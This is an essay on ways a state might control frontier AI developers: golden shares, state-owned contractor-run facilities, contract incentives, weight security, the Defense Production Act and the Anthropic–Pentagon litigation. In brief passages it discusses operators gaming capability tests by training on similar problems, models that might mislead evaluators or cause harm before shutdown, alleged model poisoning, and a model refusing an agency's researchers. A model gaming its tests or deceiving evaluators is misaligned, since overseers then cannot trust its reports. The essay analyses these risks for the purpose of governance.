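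The state's appointed director has a decisive say over content but only an ordinary vote on several other subjects. The company needs his approval to appoint or dismiss the editor-in-chief, who acts as chief censor, and he can chair the content safety committee or choose its chair. He can also call a board meeting whenever he likes.

BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board of ByteDance* (2021) reports that ByteDance negotiated to keep the state out of the parent company, which includes TikTok. ByteDance says the subsidiary in which the state holds its stake does not own ByteDance's global operations and cannot see into them. A state that wants a say over a particular product therefore needs a share in the company that controls it.

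The evidence for other companies is thinner. NDTV reports that a Weibo filing with American regulators confirms that a state investor can appoint one of three directors at a subsidiary. Business records show that the state bought 1 percent of an Alibaba unit, which also has a new director called Zhou Mo. An official at the Chinese regulator has the same name, so a link is likely but not proven. For many of the deals, outsiders don't know what rights the state received.

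Party committees give the Chinese Communist Party another way to influence companies. Chinese company law requires firms to let party organisations operate, and party rules call for one wherever a workplace has at least three party members. The committee leads on major decisions in a state-owned company, but its formal role in a private company is narrower. There it mainly promotes party policy and sees that the firm obeys the law, and it has no vote on the board. A committee secretary who is also a senior manager can have more influence than this formal role provides, though outsiders usually have to infer how much.

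The state holds special shares within the ByteDance and Alibaba groups, which both train large AI models. But the published ByteDance rights concern media content and general business decisions, and the Alibaba purchase was aimed at a video service and a web browser. None of these documents gives the state a specific veto over training a model or releasing its weights. The documented holdings also do not include a specialist developer such as DeepSeek, though Beijing may not need a special share there because it has other ways to direct private labs.

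### A veto for a frontier developer

No one seems to have published a detailed design for a golden share in an AI company, but the three cases provide most of the terms it would need. The share should be in the company that holds the model weights, and its terms should cover subsidiaries, as in 1914. Otherwise the developer could avoid the veto by moving the weights to a sister company. The charter should also forbid selling the company or changing the share's terms without the consent of the share's holder.

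A workable list might divide the six decisions as follows.

| Decision | The company needs consent to | If the holder misses the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| What to train | Start a run above a set amount of computing | The run may start |
| How to secure it | Move or copy the weights outside approved sites | The weights stay where they are |
| When to release it | Offer a model above a danger threshold, or set it to work on AI research inside the company | A service that the company can switch off may open, but it may not publish the weights |
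| Who may use it for what | Give anyone a version without its safeguards | The buyer waits |
| When to stop | Resume a run after an agreed alarm | The run stays paused |
| Who gets the money | Nothing | The question does not arise |

The list of decisions subject to veto includes internal use of a model because a developer could obey a veto on public release and still use the model to build its successor. Financial decisions such as dividends are left out because a veto over them would give its holder more bargaining power without making anything safer.

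The danger threshold could start from the companies' own rules. The Cairo Review notes that OpenAI already applies stronger controls to models with high capability in cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, or AI self-improvement. But a company that sets and measures its own threshold could adjust either the threshold or the measurement to keep its models below it, so the charter would have to fix the threshold and have an outside evaluator test models against it.

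An office should hold the veto, with a deputy who can sign when its head is away. A president can decide faster than a commission but has many other aims and could use the veto to pursue them. A defence ministry is used to keeping secrets but may also be a customer for the model. A small agency that neither buys AI nor promotes the industry has fewer conflicts of interest, although it would need engineers who could understand the test results.

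Suppose the board votes on 1 March to release a model above the threshold and sends the holder the model's test results the same day. The holder has 30 days to answer and may extend that once, by 15 days, if the results are incomplete. By 15 April at the latest, it must consent, consent with conditions or refuse, and give written reasons. The company can then change the model and apply again, or ask a court whether the matter was on the list.

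In the table, an agency's silence counts as consent if the company can undo the step, and as refusal if it cannot. Nobody can recall published weights, but a developer can usually shut down a service that runs on its own computers. This distinction is less reliable for superintelligence, because a sufficiently capable system might do permanent harm before anyone switches it off, perhaps during training. Above a second, higher threshold, silence should probably mean refusal in every row. That would stop a step from going ahead just because the agency was too overwhelmed to respond, but it would also let a hostile agency block a model by doing nothing.

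### Testing the device

The holder of a veto can block a company's next step, such as releasing a model, but cannot order the company to hire safety researchers or repair a flaw. A veto is therefore useless when the danger is a model that customers are already using. The holder can ask for hiring or repairs as a condition of consent, but this only helps if the company wants to do something the veto covers.

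The U.S. Steel terms suggest a partial remedy. Nippon promised its investment in advance, and the golden share lets the government block cuts to it. A developer could promise a fixed share of its computing for safety research, and the state could veto any reduction. The state's consent could also expire after a year, so the company would need fresh approval to keep a dangerous model in service. Neither measure lets the state direct the research; that would require a contract or a statute.

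Delay is a harder problem, because a developer whose rival is a few weeks behind can lose its lead during a 45-day review. The holder can therefore get much of the effect of a refusal by using the whole period. A shorter deadline reduces this risk but gives the evaluators less time with a system that may be trying to mislead them. The developer could shorten the final review by submitting early test results during training.

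The holder may also demand favours in return for its consent. An official who can block a release worth billions could ask for a data centre in a swing state, a discount on a defence contract or gentler treatment of a politician by the chatbot. *The Socialist Temptation of Sam Altman*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, predicts such political interference from any state stake in AI companies and cites the French government's use of its Renault shares to prevent plant closures. Protecting jobs was a declared purpose of the golden share in U.S. Steel, but an AI developer would have more to fear from demands unrelated to the share's stated aims.

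Published reasons make such trades riskier for the holder, who has to give an explanation that a court or a journalist can check. They would also have shown whether the government refused anything at Granite City. But a rule on formal decisions would not cover threats made by telephone, and Lutnick praised the fact that Burritt can settle matters in a short call with him or Trump. The company and the holder would also have to log every contact about a pending request. Some reasons would be justifiably secret, such as those that reveal a weakness attackers could exploit, and a judge with security clearance could review them.

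A narrow list of vetoes limits what the holder can trade, but it leaves the company's board to decide every case the list didn't foresee. The 1914 arrangement, a general veto with a promise of restraint, covers more emergencies but is easier to abuse. A middle course would give the holder one emergency veto on any subject, which would lapse after perhaps 14 days unless a court or legislature renewed it. I expect developers would resist even that, since a two-week delay can matter a great deal to them.

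The holder of a special share also has to know what the company is doing. Observer's *Nvidia's Governance Gaps Show Why Critical Tech Companies Need a National Security Officer* (2026) argues that no office in Washington can continuously watch every company in which the government has invested, so each company needs oversight from within. But internal oversight can be weakened. In the article's example, Nvidia's board first said that its new compliance chief would report to the board, then within a week placed that officer under the chief executive. A state-appointed director with the right to call meetings and question engineers would be harder to sideline.

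The US government has already delayed a release without owning shares in the developer. OpenAI held back the wide release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the administration's request, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake, say reports*. A law can give the government the same power over all developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes Anthropic's proposal for a testing regime in which the government could block or reverse deployments that fail. A golden share covers matters that a release law would normally leave out, such as a sale of the company, but it binds only the company that issued it.

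An analyst quoted by Business Standard expects that an American stake in OpenAI would lead other countries to demand similar arrangements in return for access to their markets. Small equity stakes can coexist because each holder takes its share of the profit, but vetoes are harder to combine. If five governments each hold a veto over a model's release, any one of them can block it.

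## State-owned facilities run by companies

In contractor operation, the state owns the building, the machines and whatever they produce, and decides the facility's mission, while a company hires the staff, manages the work and earns a fee. This lets the state set the plan, whereas a veto would only let it stop the company's. American defence relies heavily on this arrangement. Lockheed Martin, for instance, assembles the F-35 fighter in a Fort Worth factory that belongs to the Air Force.

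In the classic version, the state also reimburses the operator's costs, so taxpayers bear the loss if the work runs over budget or fails. The state owns what the facility makes, but rights to inventions vary by contract.

### DuPont at Hanford

In late 1942 the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, needed large amounts of plutonium. Physicists at the University of Chicago knew how a reactor should work, but they had never built a factory. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, asked the chemical company DuPont to design, build and operate the plant, which was built at Hanford in Washington State.

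DuPont was reluctant because a Senate inquiry in the 1930s had attacked it for its profits from the First World War, when critics were calling arms makers "merchants of death". It therefore asked for terms that would prevent another accusation of profiteering. The government paid DuPont's costs plus a fee of one dollar, and took the patents. It also covered losses and damage claims, since no one could say how dangerous the plant would be. DuPont could leave after the war, and General Electric replaced it in September 1946.

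The state decided what to make, how much, for what purpose and how secret the work would be. DuPont made most of the engineering decisions, including one that rescued the project. The physicists' design had about 1,500 tubes for uranium fuel, but DuPont's engineers insisted on 2,004, which took more time and money. When the first reactor started in September 1944, it soon shut down because xenon, a by-product of the reaction, absorbed the neutrons that kept it going. Loading fuel into the extra tubes solved the problem. Under a fixed-price contract, DuPont would have paid for those tubes out of its own profit.

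### The national laboratories

The US Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories, and outside operators run 16 of them. For example, a Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons. The department pays the costs, grades each operator every year and bases part of the operator's fee on the grade. By law, it indemnifies operators against claims from nuclear accidents. Many operators can claim ownership of inventions made at their laboratories, but the government keeps a free licence to use them.

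The department can also change the operator without closing the laboratory. The University of California ran Los Alamos alone from 1943 until 2006. After a series of security and management failures, the department put the contract out to bid and a consortium took over. Another consortium replaced it in 2018. Most of the staff stayed on under the new employer.

Withholding the operator's fee is a weaker means of control. In 2014 a drum of waste that Los Alamos had packed with the wrong absorbent burst in an underground repository in New Mexico. The repository stayed closed for almost three years. The Department of Energy withheld about 90 percent of the operator's fee for the year, about $57 million, which was far less than the accident cost the government.

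### Who would hold the weights

In an AI version, the state would supply land, power, chips and protection against foreign intelligence services, and the company would supply researchers and methods. The weights would be kept under guard on the state's computers, where the company's staff could work with them but not remove copies. The state would directly control security, release and use, and it could stop a training run by cutting the power. The company would still make thousands of daily technical choices about how to train the model.

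The contract would have to settle what happens to the training code, data and earlier models that the company brings, because the new model will incorporate much of all three. If the state owns the new model outright, the company has given away its main asset. If the company may sell a weaker version to the public, someone has to decide how weak that version must be.

DuPont's terms are a poor guide here because the bargaining positions have reversed. In 1942 the government's scientists understood the new physics and needed an industrial firm to apply it, whereas today the private labs have the science. DuPont also had a chemical business to return to and was glad to stop producing plutonium, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no other business. A developer that investors value at a trillion dollars is unlikely to work for a one-dollar fee and hand over its patents unless a war or a law leaves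 it little choice.

### The Genesis Mission and federal land

The closest current scheme on the research side is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The order, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project and directs the energy secretary to set up and run a platform that combines the laboratories' supercomputers, federal scientific data, cloud computing and AI models. It contains little on how to divide control with companies. The secretary was to write policies at a later date on who owns inventions, how to license them, which outsiders may use the platform and what security they must maintain.

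A year into the Genesis Mission, about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and companies $2.5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A consortium of supporters had grown from about 40 organisations in July to around 70. The first year's cohort has 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Although the title refers to super intelligence, the projects apply AI to problems such as fusion energy and chip design.

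The companies mostly contribute computing, model access and tokens, which lets government scientists use a company's model while the company keeps the weights. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* reports that OpenAI pledged $200 million and that Anthropic and Google pledged $150 million each. OpenAI's pledge is less than 2 percent of the $11 billion it raised from investors in November.

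Money limits the government's side as well. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told FedScoop that funding was holding back the mission's impact. Both chambers of Congress had rejected a White House request for a separate $1.2 billion budget for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft offered at most about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. As of late November, Congress had still not passed a budget for the year.

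The other scheme puts private data centres on federal land. In April 2025 the Energy Department named 16 possible sites, many of them old nuclear plants, and it later sought developers for four. In July 2026 the department chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt data centre at Paducah, Kentucky, where the government once enriched uranium. WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant* (2026) gives a cost of $100 billion and a completion date of 2031. The energy company NextEra will build and own the power plant. Brookfield was still discussing who would use the computers.

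Progress at the other sites has been uneven. At Savannah River in South Carolina, the department chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a one-gigawatt centre, but this is not a final award, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*. In August, Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department had declined the proposals it invited for Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The department has also offered up to 3,700 acres at Hanford for uses that include high-performance computing. According to HeadTopics' *US pitches 3,000 acres at Cold War-era nuclear site for energy hub*, tenants there must arrange their own electricity and pay for everything from construction to demolition.

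| Arrangement | The state supplies | The company supplies | Who pays | Who owns the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford, 1943–46 | Land, mission, indemnity | Design, construction, staff | The state | The state |
| National laboratories | Site, equipment, mission | Management and staff | Mostly the state | The state, though operators may own many inventions |
| Genesis Mission | Platform, scientific data, laboratory computers | Computing and access to models | Both | The order left this to later policies |
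| Paducah data centre | Land | Data centre and power plant | Private investors | Probably the tenants |

At Paducah the state is a landlord. It could write security or access rules into a lease, but it would not own the chips, choose the training runs or hold the weights. RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* recommends formal guidelines on how such partnerships should divide risk, security duties and the cost of decommissioning. DuPont ran reactors for the government at Savannah River from the 1950s to 1989, again for a dollar. The lease now under negotiation at Savannah River would give the state much less control than that first contract did.

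### Why a contractor cuts too far

A contract for running an AI facility cannot cover everything that matters. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, analyse what follows from such gaps. A manager provides a service, such as a prison, and can put effort e into cutting its cost and effort i into improving it. The public's benefit B and the production cost C are then

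B = B0 − b(e) + β(i)

C = C0 − c(e)

B0 and C0 are the benefit and cost of the basic service that the contract describes. c(e) is the saving from cost-cutting, and b(e) is the damage that cost-cutting does to quality. β(i) is the value of improvements, net of their cost. The manager's effort costs the manager e + i. Both sides can see all these amounts, but neither can prove them in court, so the contract cannot depend on them, and the manager can lower quality to save money without breaching it.

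Someone who cared about everyone's gains would maximise c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i. They would put effort into cutting costs until one more unit of effort saved exactly one unit after subtracting the damage. The conditions are c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1, where c′ is the extra saving per extra unit of effort, and b′ and β′ are defined in the same way.

A company in control keeps the whole saving and bears none of the damage. It cannot collect for an improvement unless the government agrees to pay more, and the paper assumes that the two split the gain equally. The company therefore maximises c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i, which gives c′(e) = 1 and ½β′(i) = 1. Because the first condition leaves out the damage and each further cut saves less than the one before, the company cuts past the efficient point until c′ falls to 1. It also innovates too little, since it receives only half the gain.

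A public employee needs the government's approval for both savings and improvements, so the two bargain over the net gain, which is the saving minus the damage plus any improvement. But the government can replace the employee and still keep part of that gain. Let λ be the fraction lost if the employee leaves. The employee maximises (λ/2)[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i. The employee now takes the damage into account, but gets at most half of any gain and so puts too little effort into both savings and improvements.

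To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose that c(e) = 4√e, b(e) = e and β(i) = 4√i, all in millions of dollars.

| | Cost-cutting effort | Saving | Damage | Innovation effort | Value of innovation | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Company in control | 4 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| State in control, λ = 1 | 0.44 | 2.67 | 0.44 | 1 | 4 | 4.8 |
| State in control, λ = 0.4 | 0.11 | 1.33 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

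The company's cost-cutting brings society no net benefit here, since the saving of 8 is offset by 4 of damage and 4 of effort. The company still profits because it doesn't pay for the damage. State control does better when the staff are irreplaceable. When λ falls to 0.4, public employees have so little reason to try that company control does better, even after counting the damage.

The paper gives the example of a detention centre in New Jersey that the company ESMOR ran for the US immigration service. ESMOR won the contract with a low bid that assumed low wages, and found that the contract's wording let it hire people who had guarded goods in warehouses. It broke the contract's training rules outright and told its guards not to share information with the officials on site. In June 1995 the detainees rioted, and the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

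### Safety as the quality in question

State ownership of the building does not solve this problem. Hart and colleagues point out that a company with the right to run a state-owned prison for a number of years has the residual control rights for those years. A contractor-run AI facility would therefore resemble the company row of the table if the operator decided unforeseen questions and kept the savings, even on federal land with federal chips. It would be closer to the state rows if a government office on site had to approve changes.

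Cost reimbursement, as at Hanford, changes the incentive in another way. The 1997 model excludes such contracts because it assumes that outsiders cannot verify costs, but it is simple to extend. If the state refunds every dollar, the operator keeps none of the savings, c(e), so it gains nothing by cutting corners but also has no reason to save. According to the paper, paying American private hospitals this way proved extremely expensive.

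For AI, though, c(e) can represent weeks instead of dollars. Suppose a contract requires a list of tests for dangerous capabilities before each stage of training. An operator in a hurry could run every test but leave inexperienced staff to interpret the results. It could stop investigating once the model passes, or even train the model on problems that resemble the tests. None of this would necessarily breach the contract. Reimbursement removes the financial motive for such shortcuts, but a bonus for finishing by a certain date would restore it.

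Careful contract drafting can shrink the gap. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a project that the state runs itself, but several of its features would fit in an operator's contract. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever training compute grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. The people who measure risk would be separate from those who manage it. A court can check whether a report arrived on time, but it can hardly check whether an engineer looked hard enough at an odd result before dismissing it as a fluke.

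In the model, the company is the better choice when cost-cutting does little damage, or when there is little to cut and public employees have weak incentives. The state is better when the damage is nearly as large as the saving and either innovation matters little or λ is close to 1. Frontier AI, like hospitals, combines serious potential damage with a great need for innovation, and the paper does not settle whether the company or the state is better for hospitals.

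The paper assigns weapons development to companies because innovation matters enormously and the buyer can test whether a weapon performs. It assigns custody of nuclear weapons to the state because a private owner could withhold them in an emergency and demand a huge payment. The government could not act until the owner had clearly broken the contract, whereas it can dismiss a general on suspicion. AI research resembles weapons development, although safety is harder to test than a missile's range, and guarding the weights of a superintelligence resembles guarding the nuclear stockpile. This is a reasonable argument for letting a company do the research on a site where the state holds the weights.

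Some of the model's assumptions fail badly for superintelligence. The model assumes that a cut never does more harm than it saves, but one missed flaw in a very capable system could outweigh all the operator's savings. The best amount of corner-cutting would then be zero, but the company would still choose the point where c′(e) = 1. The model also assumes that the government can see the quality of the work, which officials may be unable to judge. The basic version assumes that the government is honest as well. Without that assumption, politicians who take bribes contract out too much, and politicians who reward supporters with public jobs contract out too little.

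### What security requires and what it costs

Security is the main practical reason for moving AI work onto state sites. A RAND study defines five levels of protection for model weights. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no company then met the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The top two levels are meant to stop other states, and Belfield, like Aschenbrenner, thought companies might need their own government's help to do that. Labs have tightened their security in the two years since, but a company still cannot use government files to vet its staff or government intelligence to learn which attacks are coming.

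A thief could steal the weights over a network, so the most sensitive computers should have no connection to the internet. Someone could also carry the weights out, so staff need background checks and clearances, and no one should be able to copy the weights alone. The building needs armed guards, rooms that block electronic signals, and a ban on phones. The chips and cables also need to be inspected before they arrive, since an attacker may have tampered with them at the factory.

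Isolation conflicts with how developers earn money and improve their models. They sell access over the internet and use data from their customers' use to train the next model. A sealed site would have to either do without this revenue and data or send approved versions to a separate commercial system, where they would be easier to steal.

*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier lab, gives the most detailed account of how nationalization could harm a lab's research staff. A small number of researchers keep a lab at the frontier, and much of what they know is not written down. Many hold foreign passports or work on visas, so requiring security clearances would exclude some of them and divide the rest into groups that cannot talk freely with each other. Others are already rich and stay for the mission and the chance to work with good colleagues.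 Meta offered researchers tens of millions of dollars and still did not catch up with the leading labs.

Delay also matters, because a top-secret clearance can take longer than the American lead over Chinese developers, which jhallard put at about seven months in early 2026. In the main scenario of jhallard's essay, the government forces a lab to cooperate, staff slow down and leave, and the government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind. jhallard calls this a thought experiment, and it concerns coercion. A company that signed up willingly would probably lose fewer people. It could also pay staff more than the civil service does, which is one advantage of contractor operation over a state laboratory with public employees.

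Los Alamos drew many of the world's best physicists to a fenced site where censors read their mail, and it cleared scientists who had recently fled Europe. The physicists came because there was a war and they feared a German bomb. State sites can also leak, as Los Alamos did when two of its physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, gave its secrets to the Soviet Union.

This drawback may shrink as AI takes over more of the research. According to jhallard, a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable people breaks under pressure, but one in which 15 executives oversee largely automated research would look more like a defence contractor. The state would have far fewer people to keep happy and would need to grant far fewer security clearances. In the 1997 model, λ would fall, so the remaining staff would have less bargaining power against the state and, as the last row of the table shows, less reason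 to do more than the contract required.

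## Directing private companies by contract and compulsion

A state can direct a developer's work without owning its shares, buildings or models. The simplest way is to be a large customer. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. Any buyer can demand such a term and go elsewhere if the seller refuses, but a government can also tell its other suppliers what they may buy.

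Security clearances give the state a say over how a company protects its work and who does it. A company needs a facility clearance before it can handle classified projects, and the government can end those projects by withdrawing the clearance. Clearances don't affect what the company does with its commercial models.

Export rules also bind companies that sell nothing to the state. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. Under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export. A rule on weights could therefore affect which engineers may work on a model.

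### Thirteen sets of levers

Cheng and Katzke predicted soft nationalization and listed thirteen sets of levers that the US government might use, each with milder and stronger options. They did not use the six decisions, so the last column is an interpretation. The table starts with the levers that affect the fewest decisions.

| Levers | A mild version | A strong version | Decisions the strong version reaches |
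|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Monitoring of key data | Permanent officials inside the lab | None directly |
| Profit and tax | A special tax | A cap on investors' returns | Money |
| Cybersecurity | Reports of incidents | Compulsory practices and outside audits | Security |
| Customers | A list of major customers | A state agency as sole distributor | Use |
| Permitted uses | Reports on how customers use models | A state agency that decides every use | Use, release |
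| Personnel | Security clearances | Conscription of key researchers | Security, training |
| Containment | Isolated test environments | An off switch in government hands | Use, stopping |
| Development | Reports on large training runs | A ban on runs above a threshold | Training, stopping |
| Computing | Reports on chips | State ownership of the main clusters | Training, security, stopping |
| Research | Classification of some findings | State ownership of the intellectual property | Security, release, money |
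| Joint projects | A single contract | Merger of labs into a federal agency | All six |
| Shares | A minority stake | Purchase of the whole company | All six |
| Management | Government advisers | Government control of the board and executives | All six |

Oversight comes first because observing a company gives an official no power over its decisions. But most of the stronger levers depend on oversight, since a government cannot sensibly stop a training run it doesn't know about. Cheng and Katzke expect the government to use several levers at once.

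Most of the strong versions would need a new law. The existing law that people most often propose for compelling an AI company is the Defense Production Act.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, and has renewed it many times. It defines national defence broadly, and presidents have used it to obtain ventilators and baby formula as well as weapons. The Act's main power is the priority order. The government marks an order as necessary for national defence, and the company must fill it ahead of its other work.

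Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 chips to rent out next month and has promised them all to a bank. If the Pentagon places a priority order for 6,000, the bank gets 4,000 and waits for the rest. The Pentagon pays for the chips it uses, and the Defense Production Act protects the cloud company if the bank sues over the delay. Wilfully refusing a valid order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The president can also allocate scarce materials, services and facilities among users.

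The Act also lets the government demand information about industries that matter to defence. In October 2023 President Biden used this power in an executive order that required developers to report training runs above 10^26 computing operations, the results of their safety tests, and how they protected their model weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Some lawyers doubted that a power meant for industry surveys could support continuous reporting on a new technology, but no court ruled on the question.

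Lawyers also disagree about whether the government could use the Act to change the terms on which a developer supplies a model, or to change the model itself. The government's case is strongest when it demands an existing model without the developer's limits on use. It can point out that the Act lets the president require anyone he finds capable of filling an order to accept it, and that the company already supplies the product. The company can answer that the government's regulations let a supplier reject an order from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. It is uncertain whether "terms of sale" includes limits on use or only matters such as price and delivery.

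An order to retrain the model is harder to defend. The same regulations let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, and a Claude trained to do what Anthropic prohibits would arguably be a new product. The government could reply that a developer that already trains special models for the government is selling training as a service. The company might also argue that its training choices are speech, which the government may not dictate. Even if the government won, the engineers might slow down or leave, as in jhallard's scenario of a coerced lab.

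The government might instead demand the weights, with the right to modify them. The 1950 Act originally let the president requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. The government would now have to present the transfer as a compulsory sale, and the company would reply that it sells only the use of its model. The president would be in a weak position without a statute, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, even during a war. A seizure would also raise the question of compensation.

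I think a court could accept the first demand in a real emergency but would probably reject the other two unless Congress authorized them more clearly. The Pentagon came close to testing the first demand in February 2026.

### Anthropic's two limits

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts of the Anthropic dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and had a special version, Claude Gov, from March 2025. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

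Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for the public. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits, because once it had delivered a model, it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a wider deployment, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its limits with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data on Americans. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

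Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it.

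Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth then announced the designation but did not invoke the Act. He declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

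The formal designation followed on 3 March. It was based on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. On 4 March he emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. The first law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to "any person" who might do so, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

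Judge Lin in California suspended the government's actions under the first law on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. It argued instead that the company might poison a future version, and conceded that the technology itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. But she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

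The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, heard the case under the second law. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion while it decided. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

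The majority held that the 2018 law does not require a hostile motive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and partly on evidence that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. The California record makes both look less serious. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. An unnamed executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in the operation, and Amodei had assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

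The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin thought it was retaliating against speech, while the majority in Washington thought it was responding to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, read the 2018 law as requiring malicious intent, so she would have ruled for Anthropic.

Under the two rulings, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it, but Lin's injunction still blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott. According to Mondaq, contractors don't have to remove Claude until a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing.

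On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to grant one, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

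Michael said on television on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" and complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. The restrictions he described are broader than the two limits in the court record.

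### Who decides military use

While the Pentagon had a working copy of Claude, it decided in practice how to use it. Anthropic could have complained of a breach of contract afterwards, if it learned of one. Anthropic's real power was over the next model, because a deployed Claude doesn't update itself and the Pentagon needs a newly trained version to replace it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the appeals court found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. This power would grow if each new model were far better than the last, because a state's old copy would soon be obsolete.

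Hegseth mainly argued that elected leaders, not technology executives, must decide how the military fights. Thayer (2026) makes this case more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier taking the business and keeping control over lawful uses of its tool, because commanders then can't be sure the tool will be available when they need it.

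The Pentagon also denied wanting either prohibited use. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to WFMD, an American radio station. If so, the limits would have restricted the Pentagon little at the time. But a ministry can reasonably object to a private company writing rules for it, even rules it means to follow, because the two may later disagree about what the rules cover.

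Amodei agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He argued that a company that believes its product will fail at a task may decline to sell it for that task, and the customer can go elsewhere. He also doubted that "lawful" was a sufficient limit while the law on surveillance lagged behind the technology. Officials are usually the first to decide what is lawful, often in secret, so that limit leaves them considerable discretion.

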